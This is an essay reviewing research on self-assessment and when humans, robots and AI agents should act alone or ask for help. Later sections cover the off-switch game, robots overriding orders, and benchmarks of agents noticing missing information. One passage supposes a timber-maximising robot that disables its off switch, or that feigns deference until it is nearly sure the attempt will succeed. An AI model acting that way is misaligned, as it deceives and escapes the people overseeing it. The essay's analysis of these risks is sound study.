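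Research on self-efficacy has the same difficulty. In the seven meta-analyses of self-efficacy that Zell and Krizan included, its average correlation with performance was 0.30. They count this as a sign that people have some insight into their abilities, whereas the Human Flourishing Lab treats efficacy as something that supports achievement. Both could be partly right. Confidence may help people succeed, or people may be confident because they know they are good. The correlation alone can't separate the two, and the better people are at judging themselves, the less of it can be attributed to the effects of confidence.

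Bortolotti also describes contrary evidence that students with inflated views of their academic ability felt better at first, but over time lost interest in their studies and suffered a fall in self-esteem. Their grades were no better than those of more realistic students, and when they missed the grades they had expected, they decided that grades weren't so important. Young describes a study more favourable to overestimation, in which the people who most overestimated their performance on various tests seemed to be the most satisfied with their lives, though this does not show that they achieved more. She also cites a review by Jennifer Beer and Michelle Harris, who conclude that the research does not yet show whether people are better off with or without insight into themselves.

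Even when confidence raises effort, it may not have to be excessive. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of passing an exam if she studies a little and a 60% chance if she studies hard. She believes that hard study would give her a 90% chance, so she studies hard, and her real chance rises to 60%. But the true figures would also have given her a good reason to study hard, since doing so improves her chances by half. Her overestimate helped her only if the true figures would not have persuaded her.

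It is also unclear how much these gains bear on autonomy. When critics say that the arthritic pianist who overrates his hands is still the author of his life, they separate governing oneself from succeeding. They can't then argue that an overconfident novelist governs herself better because her third book sold. The gains bear more directly on agency if agency partly depends on how much a person attempts and how long she keeps at it. In that sense, the novelist exercises more agency than her friend.

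### How much evidence before giving up?

In "Grit" (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul claim that it can be reasonable to stay confident after repeated failure. They think people often abandon difficult goals because they stop believing they will succeed, not because they lack willpower. Persistent people resist this loss of confidence even though rejections and injuries are real evidence that they may fail. Morton and Paul defend this persistence by arguing that evidence doesn't determine exactly when to change one's mind, and that someone pursuing a long and difficult goal may reasonably require more evidence than a bystander would before doing so.

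Some arithmetic shows why a person might want to be slow to give up. Suppose a young mathematician is 60% sure she has the talent for research. Journals reject 60% of papers by people with the talent and 90% of papers by people without it. A first rejection should lower her confidence to 50%, a second to 40% and a fourth to 23%. The table compares two policies she and others like her might adopt.

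| Policy | Talented people who give up | Untalented people who give up |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the first two papers are both rejected | 36% | 81% |
| Stop only if the first four are all rejected | 13% | 66% |

The first policy loses more than a third of the people who have the talent, though it seems sensible because someone with two rejections probably lacks it. The second policy keeps most of the talented people, but it also encourages more people without the talent and makes everyone who eventually stops write two more papers first.

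She could persist without overconfidence by accepting that her chances are 23% and submitting another paper anyway. Morton and Paul would presumably say that few people can do this for years, because believing that one will probably fail makes it hard to keep going. They are defending a way of holding beliefs as well as a way of acting, but the example leaves no room for the former because its figures determine what she ought to believe. Real mathematicians don't have such figures. Nobody can tell a beginner how often talented people get rejected, so two sensible people may draw different conclusions from the same three letters.

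This argument defends being slow to revise one's opinion of oneself much better than it defends being wrong. A person who needs a lot of evidence to change her mind will hold on to a correct estimate through a run of bad luck as firmly as she holds on to an inflated one. Morton and Paul accept that persistence is often irrational, and think that whether it is depends partly on the circumstances in which a person normally acts. They don't say that she may ignore the evidence for ever. Their argument therefore fits quite well with requiring self-estimates to respond to evidence, and it helps to explain why a hiker may reasonably excuse a fall or two before she concludes that she is bad at fording rivers.

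Someone may also be able to keep going without a favourable estimate. Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, argues that hope can motivate persistent people partly through what they attend to, and that this can be practically rational. A person can hope for something that she thinks unlikely. The John Templeton Foundation's *A Glass at Least Half Full* describes a related kind of optimism that involves no claim about the facts. When Pollyanna, the heroine of a children's book, gets a pair of crutches instead of the doll she wanted, she decides to be glad that she doesn't need them. The mathematician could similarly keep her mind on the paper that might get accepted while knowing that it probably won't. Psychologists would have to test whether this would sustain most people for as long as overconfidence does.

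### Deciding and predicting

Berislav Marušić thinks some apparent overconfidence isn't a misjudgement. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he discusses people who promise or resolve to do things people often fail to do. Suppose nine out of ten smokers who resolve to quit are smoking again within a year. If a woman who has just resolved to quit says her chances are about 10%, she sounds as if she hasn't really resolved. But if she says she will quit, she seems to be disregarding the evidence.

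Marušić's solution is that the smoker can answer the question "Will I quit?" by thinking about whether to quit, rather than by making a forecast, because whether she smokes is up to her. If she decides that she has good enough reasons to quit, she may conclude that she will. A statistician can't answer the question this way because the decision isn't his.

This is close to the view of Richard Moran, who argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people don't ordinarily learn their own minds by observing themselves as they would observe someone else. A person who wants to know what she intends to do this evening usually has to make up her mind. If the smoker consults only her past record, she is predicting whether she will smoke again instead of deciding. Marušić follows Sartre in thinking that this evades responsibility. The smoker has promised her daughter that she will stop, and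 her daughter could fairly complain if she were given only an estimate of the chance that her mother will do so.

The argument applies only to what is up to the agent. A hiker's confidence that she will cross a river has two factors, her confidence that she will try and her confidence that trying would be enough. Marušić gives her a reason not to treat the first as a mere forecast, but no reason to raise the second, because her decision can't change the river or her body. Self-assessment here is mostly about the second factor. So one could accept everything Marušić says about resolutions and still require the hiker to judge her strength accurately.

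The two factors are harder to separate for the smoker, since people can be good or bad at keeping resolutions. Suppose she is 99% likely to hold out on any given day, independently of the other days. On any morning, it seems entirely up to her whether she smokes, yet her chance of lasting a whole year is less than 3%. Both views of her are correct, because she does decide each day, and the forecast fairly summarizes how a long series of such decisions tends to go.

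The smoker could instead resolve only to try to quit, and estimate her odds of success as accurately as she can. This works well for a golfer, who can aim at the hole while knowing that she misses most putts of that length. It works less well for the smoker, because each time she is offered a cigarette, she either keeps her resolution or breaks it. If she tells her daughter only that she will try, she gives herself an excuse in advance.

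A smoker can resolve to quit and still let her record guide how she does it. If she has given in six times at parties, she can stay away from parties for a month, get rid of her cigarettes and ask a friend to answer the phone at midnight. She can do all this without treating her smoking as something that merely happens to her. If she refuses such help because she has made up her mind this time, she expects too much of her decision. Moran and Marušić are right that people can avoid responsibility by forecasting what they will do, but people can also avoid it by refusing to consider the forecast.

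### What failure costs, and whom

Confidence helps most when a person isn't trying hard enough. More of it probably wouldn't have helped Kruger and Dunning's low scorers solve more card problems, since they already thought they had solved more than half. They lacked the method, which they learned from ten minutes of instruction. A person who is sure she has a skill has no reason to seek instruction, so overestimating herself can make her try harder at a task but put less effort into learning how to do it.

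The benefit of overconfidence also depends on what the agent loses if she is wrong. A novelist whose book fails has lost some evenings and can write another. Overconfidence helps her, as it does the young mathematician, because she can fail several times before she succeeds. The hiker may get only one attempt at crossing a flooded river, and being slow to learn from failure doesn't help someone who dies the first time she fails. People can also lose by underestimating themselves. Zell and Krizan mention research on people who do this and never pursue careers in which they might have done well.

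Sometimes the harm from overconfidence falls on other people. *Flawed Self-Assessment* mentions chief executives whose confidence leads them to propose acquisitions that lower their own company's stock price. Shareholders bear much of that loss, as patients bear much of the harm when a doctor is too sure of a diagnosis. The Brains Blog's *Optimism ignorance or hope* recalls that in February 2020, people in many European countries put their own risk of catching COVID-19 at about 1%, after leading epidemiologists had predicted it could infect 40–70% of the world's population. People who think they won't catch a disease may take fewer precautions against spreading it. Bortolotti argues that an illusion can help someone pursue her goals, but that argument gives the people around her no reason to accept the risk.

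It might be best to be realistic when deciding whether to start something and confident while doing it. People seem to manage something like this to a small extent. Bortolotti cites research suggesting that their optimism tends to fade just before they find out how they have done, perhaps because they are preparing for bad news. But few tasks divide neatly into deciding and doing. A hiker halfway across a river may keep calm and place her feet better if she believes she can make it, but she still has to decide with every step whether to turn back.

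## When is confident independence dangerous?

An agent that acts alone and overrates itself will sooner or later attempt something it can't do, with nobody there to stop it. People who worry about overconfident surgeons, pilots and machines usually have an argument like this in mind. Some overconfident agents do hardly any harm, such as a novelist who works alone and overrates her talent. A small model helps to show when confident independence is dangerous.

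### Acting or asking

Suppose a hiker's route crosses many rivers, and at each one she can wade alone or hire a guide. Getting across alone is worth 10 to her. If the river sweeps her away, she loses her rucksack and breaks some ribs, which is worth −90. The guide never fails, but he is slow and charges a fee, so crossing with him is worth only 4.

If p is her chance of getting across alone, wading is worth 10p − 90(1 − p) on average, or 100p − 90. She would break even at 90%. But the guide offers her a sure 4, so wading is the better choice only if her chance exceeds 94%.

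That figure depends on the payoffs and on how reliable the guide is. If failing meant a loss of only 10, she should wade whenever her chance of success exceeded 70%. If failing meant no loss, she should wade whenever it exceeded 40%. If the guide were so unreliable that crossing with him was worth −20 on average, she should wade at anything above 70%, even with the original loss of 90. So a hiker who correctly puts her chance at 80% may be reckless to wade one river and sensible to wade another.

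Thresholds like this go back to early work on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a clerk. According to VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues*, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) was the first paper to bring rejection into the problem. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then described the best rejection rule and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate.

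Chow's rule compares the losses from getting a case right, getting it wrong and rejecting it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) relates the threshold to how much worse rejecting a case is than getting it right, divided by how much worse getting it wrong is than getting it right. For the hiker, hiring the guide is 6 worse than wading successfully, and being swept away is 100 worse. She should hire him when her chance of failing exceeds 6/100, which means her chance of success is below the same 94% threshold as before. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, that one should reject a case if the expected loss from deciding it is at least the loss from rejecting it. This covers failures of different sizes, so a small chance of drowning can outweigh a large chance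 of wet boots.

Guan and colleagues say that the rule is optimal only if one knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a probability is on. If the hiker's chance is above 94%, it makes no difference whether it is 95% or 99%. If it is 60% and she thinks it is 75%, she still hires the guide.

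A hiker's mistake about her ability to cross a river does harm when it moves her estimate across the threshold at which she decides to try. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes of data. A hiker who overrates herself in muddy water but not in clear water could similarly demand more confidence of herself at muddy rivers, but she would first have to discover this bias.

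### What it is worth to tell the fords apart

Suppose she is certain to get across half the fords, which are easy, and has a 60% chance of getting across the rest, which are hard. Wading is worth 10 at an easy ford and −30 at a hard one. The table shows how five hikers with the same strength and skill would do.

| What the hiker believes | Easy fords | Hard fords | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can cross anything | wades, 10 | wades, −30 | −10 |
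| She has an 80% chance at every ford | hires, 4 | hires, 4 | 4 |
| 100% at easy fords, 60% at hard ones | wades, 10 | hires, 4 | 7 |
| 90% at easy fords, 50% at hard ones | hires, 4 | hires, 4 | 4 |
| 100% at easy fords, 95% at hard ones | wades, 10 | wades, −30 | −10 |

A hiker who knows only that she succeeds 80% of the time is well calibrated. This knowledge leads her to hire the guide at every ford, which gets her 4 instead of −10. But she also pays him at all the fords she could have crossed alone. To reach 7, she must be able to tell the easy fords from the hard ones.

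The hikers in the last two rows can tell the fords apart perfectly, but the underconfident one in the fourth row never feels sure enough to wade, and the last one wades everywhere. They do no better than the hikers in the first two rows, who can't tell the fords apart at all.

Hiring the guide at an easy ford leaves a hiker 6 worse off than wading, while wading a hard one leaves her 34 worse off than hiring him. If she has to err in one direction, she should therefore ask for help too often. Even so, over a hundred fords the underconfident hiker loses 300 compared with one who judges herself accurately. The guide may also get tired of her, or be busy taking her across a stream when somebody else needs him.

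If failure carried no penalty, wading would be worth 6 at the hard fords, which is better than the guide's 4. The hiker who thinks she can cross anything would then average 8, and knowing her limits better would not raise that average. Her confidence is dangerous only if some failures carry a large penalty, she can't tell where they are likely, and she has a better option there than trying. Even without a guide, she could turn back at every river and get 0, which is better than −10.

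The model also leaves out the practice the hiker loses by hiring the guide. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *Position* about AI agents built on language models. They think such an agent should use an external tool, such as a search engine, only when it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning about what it already has. In their framework, the agent estimates its chance of managing without the tool and can delegate when this falls below a threshold. They argue that an agent which keeps delegating tasks it could have managed may get the right answers but won't get better at those tasks itself.

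But Wang and colleagues' argument is about tasks the agent can already do reliably, so it doesn't justify the hiker attempting hard fords alone, at an average loss of 30 each time. She can instead practise in shallow water, or wade while the guide stands just downstream to catch her.

### Being unsure whether one should

Unlike the hiker, who wants to cross but doubts whether she can, an agent may be sure that it can do something but doubt whether it should. Suppose a gardening robot can easily cut down an old apple tree but doesn't know whether its owner wants the tree gone.

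*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses decisions of this kind. The robot has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its own off switch. It can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, because only the human knows what the action is worth.

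Suppose felling the tree is worth 10 to the owner if she wants it gone and −10 if she doesn't, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that she wants it gone. Felling it at once is worth 6 − 4, or 2, on average. If the robot asks first and she always decides correctly, it fells the tree in the 60% of cases where she wants it gone and does nothing in the rest, so asking is worth 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, however confident the robot is. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision carries information about the action's worth. If the human's decisions were unrelated to the action's worth, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

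Even a robot that knew exactly what its owner valued could have reason to ask her, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't, for example that the neighbour's wall is leaning on the tree.

### How good the judge has to be

Real owners make mistakes, so suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. The robot then fells an unloved tree with probability 0.6(1 − e) and a cherished one with probability 0.4e, so waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. If she is wrong a tenth of the time, waiting is worth 5. At e = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as felling the tree at once, and above that the robot does better to fell the tree without waiting for her answer.

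The break-even point of 0.4 is also the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should defer to a person who errs less often than it would. If it were justifiably 95% sure that she wanted the tree gone, it should ask her only if she errs less than 5% of the time. So an agent deciding whether to defer has to compare its own reliability with the other person's, and it can misjudge either.

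Suppose the robot is 99% sure when its evidence supports only 60%, and its owner errs 5% of the time. The robot will consider her less reliable than itself and cut down the tree without asking. That is worth 2, while asking would have been worth 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced what it achieved, and this loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

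A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, an owner who errs 27% of the time over a tree worth 10 would err only 12% of the time over one worth 20. This makes deferring more attractive for important decisions, at least if the person understands the stakes. Their counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on his own. The car can be nearly certain that it should drive him there safely, and he cannot judge how well it is doing, so giving him an off switch would be irresponsible.

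### When obedience costs value

An owner may also give orders instead of just approving plans, and some of those orders will be mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence about what the person wants and then does what seems best for her. Suppose a woman has asked for oat milk in her coffee on forty-nine mornings and asks for goat milk on the fiftieth. The obedient robot would bring goat milk, but the other would probably conclude that she misspoke and bring oat milk.

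Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot makes the best use of its evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and does better unless the person's orders are always right. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, a robot that learned from orders obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Its advantage over an obedient robot was eventually larger with an erratic person than with a sensible one, but it took longer to learn what the erratic person wanted.

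The proof assumes that the robot's model of what people care about is complete. Suppose the gardening robot's model covers only neatness and sunlight. Its owner orders it to leave an overgrown hedge alone until autumn because birds are nesting there. No preference about neatness and sunlight would explain this order, so the robot assumes it is a mistake and cuts the hedge.

When Milli and colleagues removed relevant features from a robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

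They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders it receives and checks how often it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. If its model is sound and the orders are sensible, it should nearly always have chosen the same action. If it wouldn't have, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no long-run harm when they weren't. The check is a kind of self-assessment in which the robot estimates whether it understands its owner well enough to overrule her.

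### A robot that asks which bowl

In the example, the hiker and the gardening robot can look up their probabilities. A real robot usually has only a score of its own confidence, which may have little to do with how often it succeeds. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for getting a dependable success rate even when these scores are unreliable.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then scores all five as answers to a multiple-choice question. If exactly one option scores above a threshold, the robot goes ahead with it. If several do, it asks the person to choose among them.

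The threshold comes from past cases with known answers, by a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose there are 99 such cases, and the user wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time. The researchers take the score that the model gave to the right answer in each case, list these scores from highest to lowest, and use the 85th as the threshold. If a new case is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the enlarged list. It therefore has an 85% chance of landing in the top 85, which is to say of passing. (Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases and a somewhat stricter calculation, so that they could keep the same threshold for many new cases.)

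Suppose the 85th score is 0.20. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one gets 0.35, the robot asks which bowl to use. If they get 0.90 and 0.05, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave.

This reasoning works even if the model scores its own answers poorly. Such a model often gives the right answer a low score, which lowers the threshold, so more wrong options pass and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they tried another model, GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options regardless of their content. It still met the 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for their main model.

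Both robots had to ask for help often. In a harder test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to someone's partly unknown tastes. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. Without help, though, it would have planned correctly in only 41% of the trials.

KnowNo's target also applies only to choosing the right plan. In the kitchen, the robot with the main model chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot has an accurate description of what is in front of it and can carry out whatever it chooses. KnowNo is therefore mostly a method for finding out what a person means, and is much less useful for judging whether the robot can do the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an earlier system, SayCan, combined the language model's scores with estimates of whether each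 skill would work in the robot's current situation. But SayCan didn't ask for clarification.

The method also doesn't determine what success rate is good enough. A robot that succeeds 85% of the time may be fine for sorting toy food, but with the hiker's payoffs, it would lose 5 per task on average even if there were no penalty for asking questions. A failure is also worse when a single wrong option passes, because the robot acts on it without asking, whereas if several options pass and all are wrong, the person can tell the robot to stop.

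### Unfamiliar conditions

KnowNo's guarantee depends on new cases being like the old ones. Suppose the robot moves to a household with melamine bowls, which look suitable for a microwave but aren't. The model gives a score of 0.95 to putting one in the microwave, no other option passes the threshold, and the robot goes ahead. The threshold worked in the old kitchen, where a score of 0.95 nearly always meant the robot was right. In the new kitchen, the robot's success rate can fall far below 85% without the robot asking any more questions than before.

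Rare cases can cause similar trouble even at home, because the guarantee applies to the average success rate. A robot that succeeds at 95% of everyday tasks and 45% of unusual ones will meet an 85% target if a fifth of its tasks are unusual. The guarantee also holds only if the person answers the robot's questions correctly, so the problem of the erring owner applies here too.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a machine to turn down a case. The case may be ambiguous, as when an instruction fits two bowls equally well. Or it may be too different from the machine's training data, perhaps because the world has changed or a sensor has broken. To catch novel cases, designers can add a separate filter that first compares each case with the training data, without using the machine's confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues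 note that such filters usually detect only novelty, so a robot that meets both kinds of case needs another way to detect ambiguity.

People can use the same trick. A hiker who has learned to trust her sense of a current on slow lowland rivers may feel just as sure beside a glacier-fed river. Before she relies on that sense, she can ask whether she has ever crossed a river like this one, which she can answer without knowing how well she would do in it.

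Several later methods build on KnowNo or on the same technique. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that the robot needs less help, but it still assumes that all cases come from one unchanging source. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also tries to reduce needless questions. It first estimates what the user might want, then how likely each action is given that. It also makes the model account for the possibility that none of the robot's available actions is right. This reduces overconfidence when the robot can't do the task, a limit that KnowNo mostly leaves out.

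*When Environments Shift* (2026) presents a more robust form of conformal prediction for changed conditions. Robust methods can keep a guarantee valid under some changes, but they have to assume something about how the new conditions might differ from the old, so a designer who has never thought of melamine may not have allowed for it.

### Knowing one's limits without meaning well

In all of these models, the agent starts with decent aims. The robot in the off-switch game tries to do what is best for its owner, Milli and colleagues assume that the person and robot share the same goals, and KnowNo tries to follow the instruction it receives. The hiker mostly puts herself at risk. Knowing its limits helps an agent achieve its aims, which is good for other people only if they would want it to succeed.

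A ferryman can cross in a storm without a pilot or wait for one, with the same payoffs as the hiker. He has an 80% chance of getting across without a pilot and knows it. But if the boat sinks, he bears only 10 of the loss of 90, and his passengers bear the rest. Crossing without a pilot is worth 8 − 2, or 6, to him, which beats the 4 he would get by waiting. Counting everyone's losses, it is worth 8 − 18, or −10. He judges his ability correctly, so better self-assessment wouldn't protect the passengers. They would be safer if he cared about them or had to compensate them.

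Self-knowledge sometimes makes matters worse, because it can help someone who does harm avoid getting caught. Suppose a burglar can safely open half the locks in a street, and has a 60% chance of opening each of the others without being caught. If he overrates himself and tries ten houses, five of each kind, he has only an 8% chance of getting through all ten. If he knows which locks are risky for him, he can rob five houses safely and bring in a more skilled accomplice for the rest.

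The off-switch argument also fails for an agent of this kind. Suppose the gardening robot was built to produce as much timber as possible, so felling the tree is worth 10 to it whatever the owner wants. If she allows it 60% of the time, asking her is worth 6 to the robot, while disabling the switch and felling the tree is worth 10. Being unsure what she wants gives the robot no reason to wait, because it isn't trying to give her what she wants.

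Such a robot might still wait if its attempt to disable the switch might fail. If a failed attempt counted as −90, trying would beat asking only when the chance of success exceeded 96%. An overconfident robot would try too early, and its owner would probably discover what it was built to do while she could still stop it. A robot that judged its chances accurately would keep asking permission until it was nearly certain to succeed. Until then, the owner could not tell it from a well-meaning robot only by how readily it asked.

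## Do AI agents know their limits and act on that knowledge?

AI agents already write software, query databases and handle customers' orders with little supervision. Most agents that researchers now test combine a language model, a program that produces text, with tools that let it act, for example by running code. Several groups have begun to measure whether these agents notice when they should stop or ask, and whether they then do so.

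### Who decides when an agent asks?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without involving its user. Autonomy in this sense means independence rather than self-government. The paper treats it as a design choice, separate from what the agent can do, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

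In their example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model and tools at every level of autonomy. An operator plans the work herself, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report for her. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer receives a finished report. She can read the agent's log while it works, but her only control is an emergency off switch.

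Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that deliberately asks its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. By these definitions, asking for help doesn't reduce an AI's agency.

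Choosing an agent's level of autonomy doesn't fully settle when it should ask for help, though. An agent can follow the rule "ask before you log in anywhere" because a login screen is easy to recognise, but the rule "ask if you have misunderstood the request" is useless if the agent can't tell when it has. Feng and colleagues list both when an agent should consult its user and how it can know which actions need approval as open questions.

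Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, say that developers should aim for "selective escalation" rather than full autonomy. An agent with this skill works alone where it can and asks for help when it can't get what it needs by exploring and reasoning. Two agents that each ask their user ten questions might count as equally independent, but if one asks about real gaps and the other about things it could have looked up, only the first has this skill.

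### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that people should keep some control in any case. Their scale measures how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between two paths, picks tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance.

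Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks of agents under fourteen values, such as efficiency, privacy and safety. They concluded that autonomy can increase some benefits but that risks to people grow as users give up control. Steps that are harmless separately may do damage together, and an agent that writes its own code might get round a safeguard that its developers thought secure. They also recall that in 1980, computers falsely showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This example is stronger evidence for independent checks than for human judgement, since those people relied on other machines.

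Better self-assessment would reduce only some of these risks. An agent that knew its abilities perfectly would make fewer mistakes, but a criminal could still trick it into sending confidential files, a task it is well able to do. So someone could accept that agents will learn to judge their abilities accurately and still agree with Mitchell and colleagues.

Feng and colleagues are a little more open to full autonomy than Mitchell and colleagues. They suggest that an agent may do better alone if the material is so complex that its user would introduce errors, and that developers might reasonably build such an agent for an environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. The two groups also classify some agents differently. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs but checks every doubtful step with its user belongs in the middle of Feng and colleagues' scale. It seems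 to belong at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, unless restrictions on what its programs can access count as constraints set in advance.

### Noticing what is missing

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench to measure selective escalation. It has 300 tasks, half programming and half database queries. Specialists removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. For example, one query about motor racing asks for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks about countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. A third asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

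The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question is about one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the missing information. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". The agent usually has to start work before it can find the gaps. When Trinh and colleagues gave one model the database tasks without access to the databases, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

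These gaps are task limits, but unlike a flooded river, each one disappears once the agent asks the right question.

The four models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. The table shows the results for the database tasks.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that concerned a gap |
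|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps, and the best model solved only about a tenth of the tasks.

The fall in solved tasks overstates how often the better models miss gaps, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each gap, independently of the others, would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only 13% of the time. It would do so at least once in three attempts 34% of the time. So Claude Opus 4.6 could notice most gaps in the database tasks and still fail most of the tasks. The two GPT models, however, did poorly even when measured gap by gap, asking about fewer than a quarter of them.

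The last two columns of the table are known as recall and precision. An agent can get high recall by asking about everything, and high precision by asking one safe question and guessing the rest. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine the two in a score called Ask-F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. If an agent asks fifty questions and uncovers four of five gaps, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks one good question and stops scores 33%, and one that uncovers four gaps with five questions scores 80%.

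The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway, rather like the brain-injured patients who can describe a deficit but don't use this knowledge when they act. (Another language model sorted the failures into classes, so these percentages are only as good as its judgement.)

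Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for a question about a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, so a question was worth asking whenever it had more than a 25% chance of being about a new gap. At the end of a task, the model also earned a reward for the share of gaps it had uncovered. Its precision and recall both improved on tasks it hadn't seen, and it solved more of them. A model trained only on database queries also got better at asking about programming, and vice versa.

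Trinh and colleagues take this transfer as evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The rise in precision supports this interpretation, since a model that had only learned to ask more often would probably have asked more irrelevant questions too. But every task in the benchmark contains several gaps, so the model may partly have learned that there is always something to ask about. Testing it on tasks with no gaps, where it should ask nothing, would help distinguish these explanations.

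### Recognising a blocked task and stopping

Some tasks are impossible because nobody can supply what is missing. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered solvable tasks so that no agent could complete them. One altered task asks for the recovery of eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent should say that this is impossible and stop. Chen and colleagues also kept the original tasks to detect agents that gave up too often. The tasks include typing commands into a computer and serving a shop's customers.

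These are again task limits, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from competence limits. An agent is right to attempt a feasible task even if it fails.

In one baseline test, the agent had instructions for formally abandoning a task. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked computer tasks (84.4%) but responded fully correctly in only 26 (40.6%). A fully correct response required the agent to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, and formally abandon the task itself, giving the right reason. In a separate check, the harness (the software around the model) wrote every abandonment notice. Without the rule that the agent must write the notice itself, 53 of the 64 tasks would have counted as successes.

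The agent may have known it should stop and carried on in fewer than 44% of cases, because it could also fail the stricter standard by stopping without the formal notice or by giving the wrong reason in it. The difference between the two scores also can't show how much recognising an obstacle changes what an agent does, because the obstacles that are easiest to recognise may be in tasks that are easiest to abandon. Researchers could estimate this effect by pointing out the obstacle in randomly chosen runs and comparing what the agent does with and without this help.

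Chen and colleagues next tried to improve the agent's behaviour by changing its harness, including its instructions and stopping rules, without retraining the model. An automatic search proposed changes over eight rounds and kept the harness with the best score. When only correct abandonment earned points, the share of blocked computer tasks that the agent handled fully correctly rose from 45% to 94%. But the search had used these same tasks to choose the harness.

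The results on new customer-service tasks were much worse:

| Harness | Blocked tasks handled fully correctly | Feasible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
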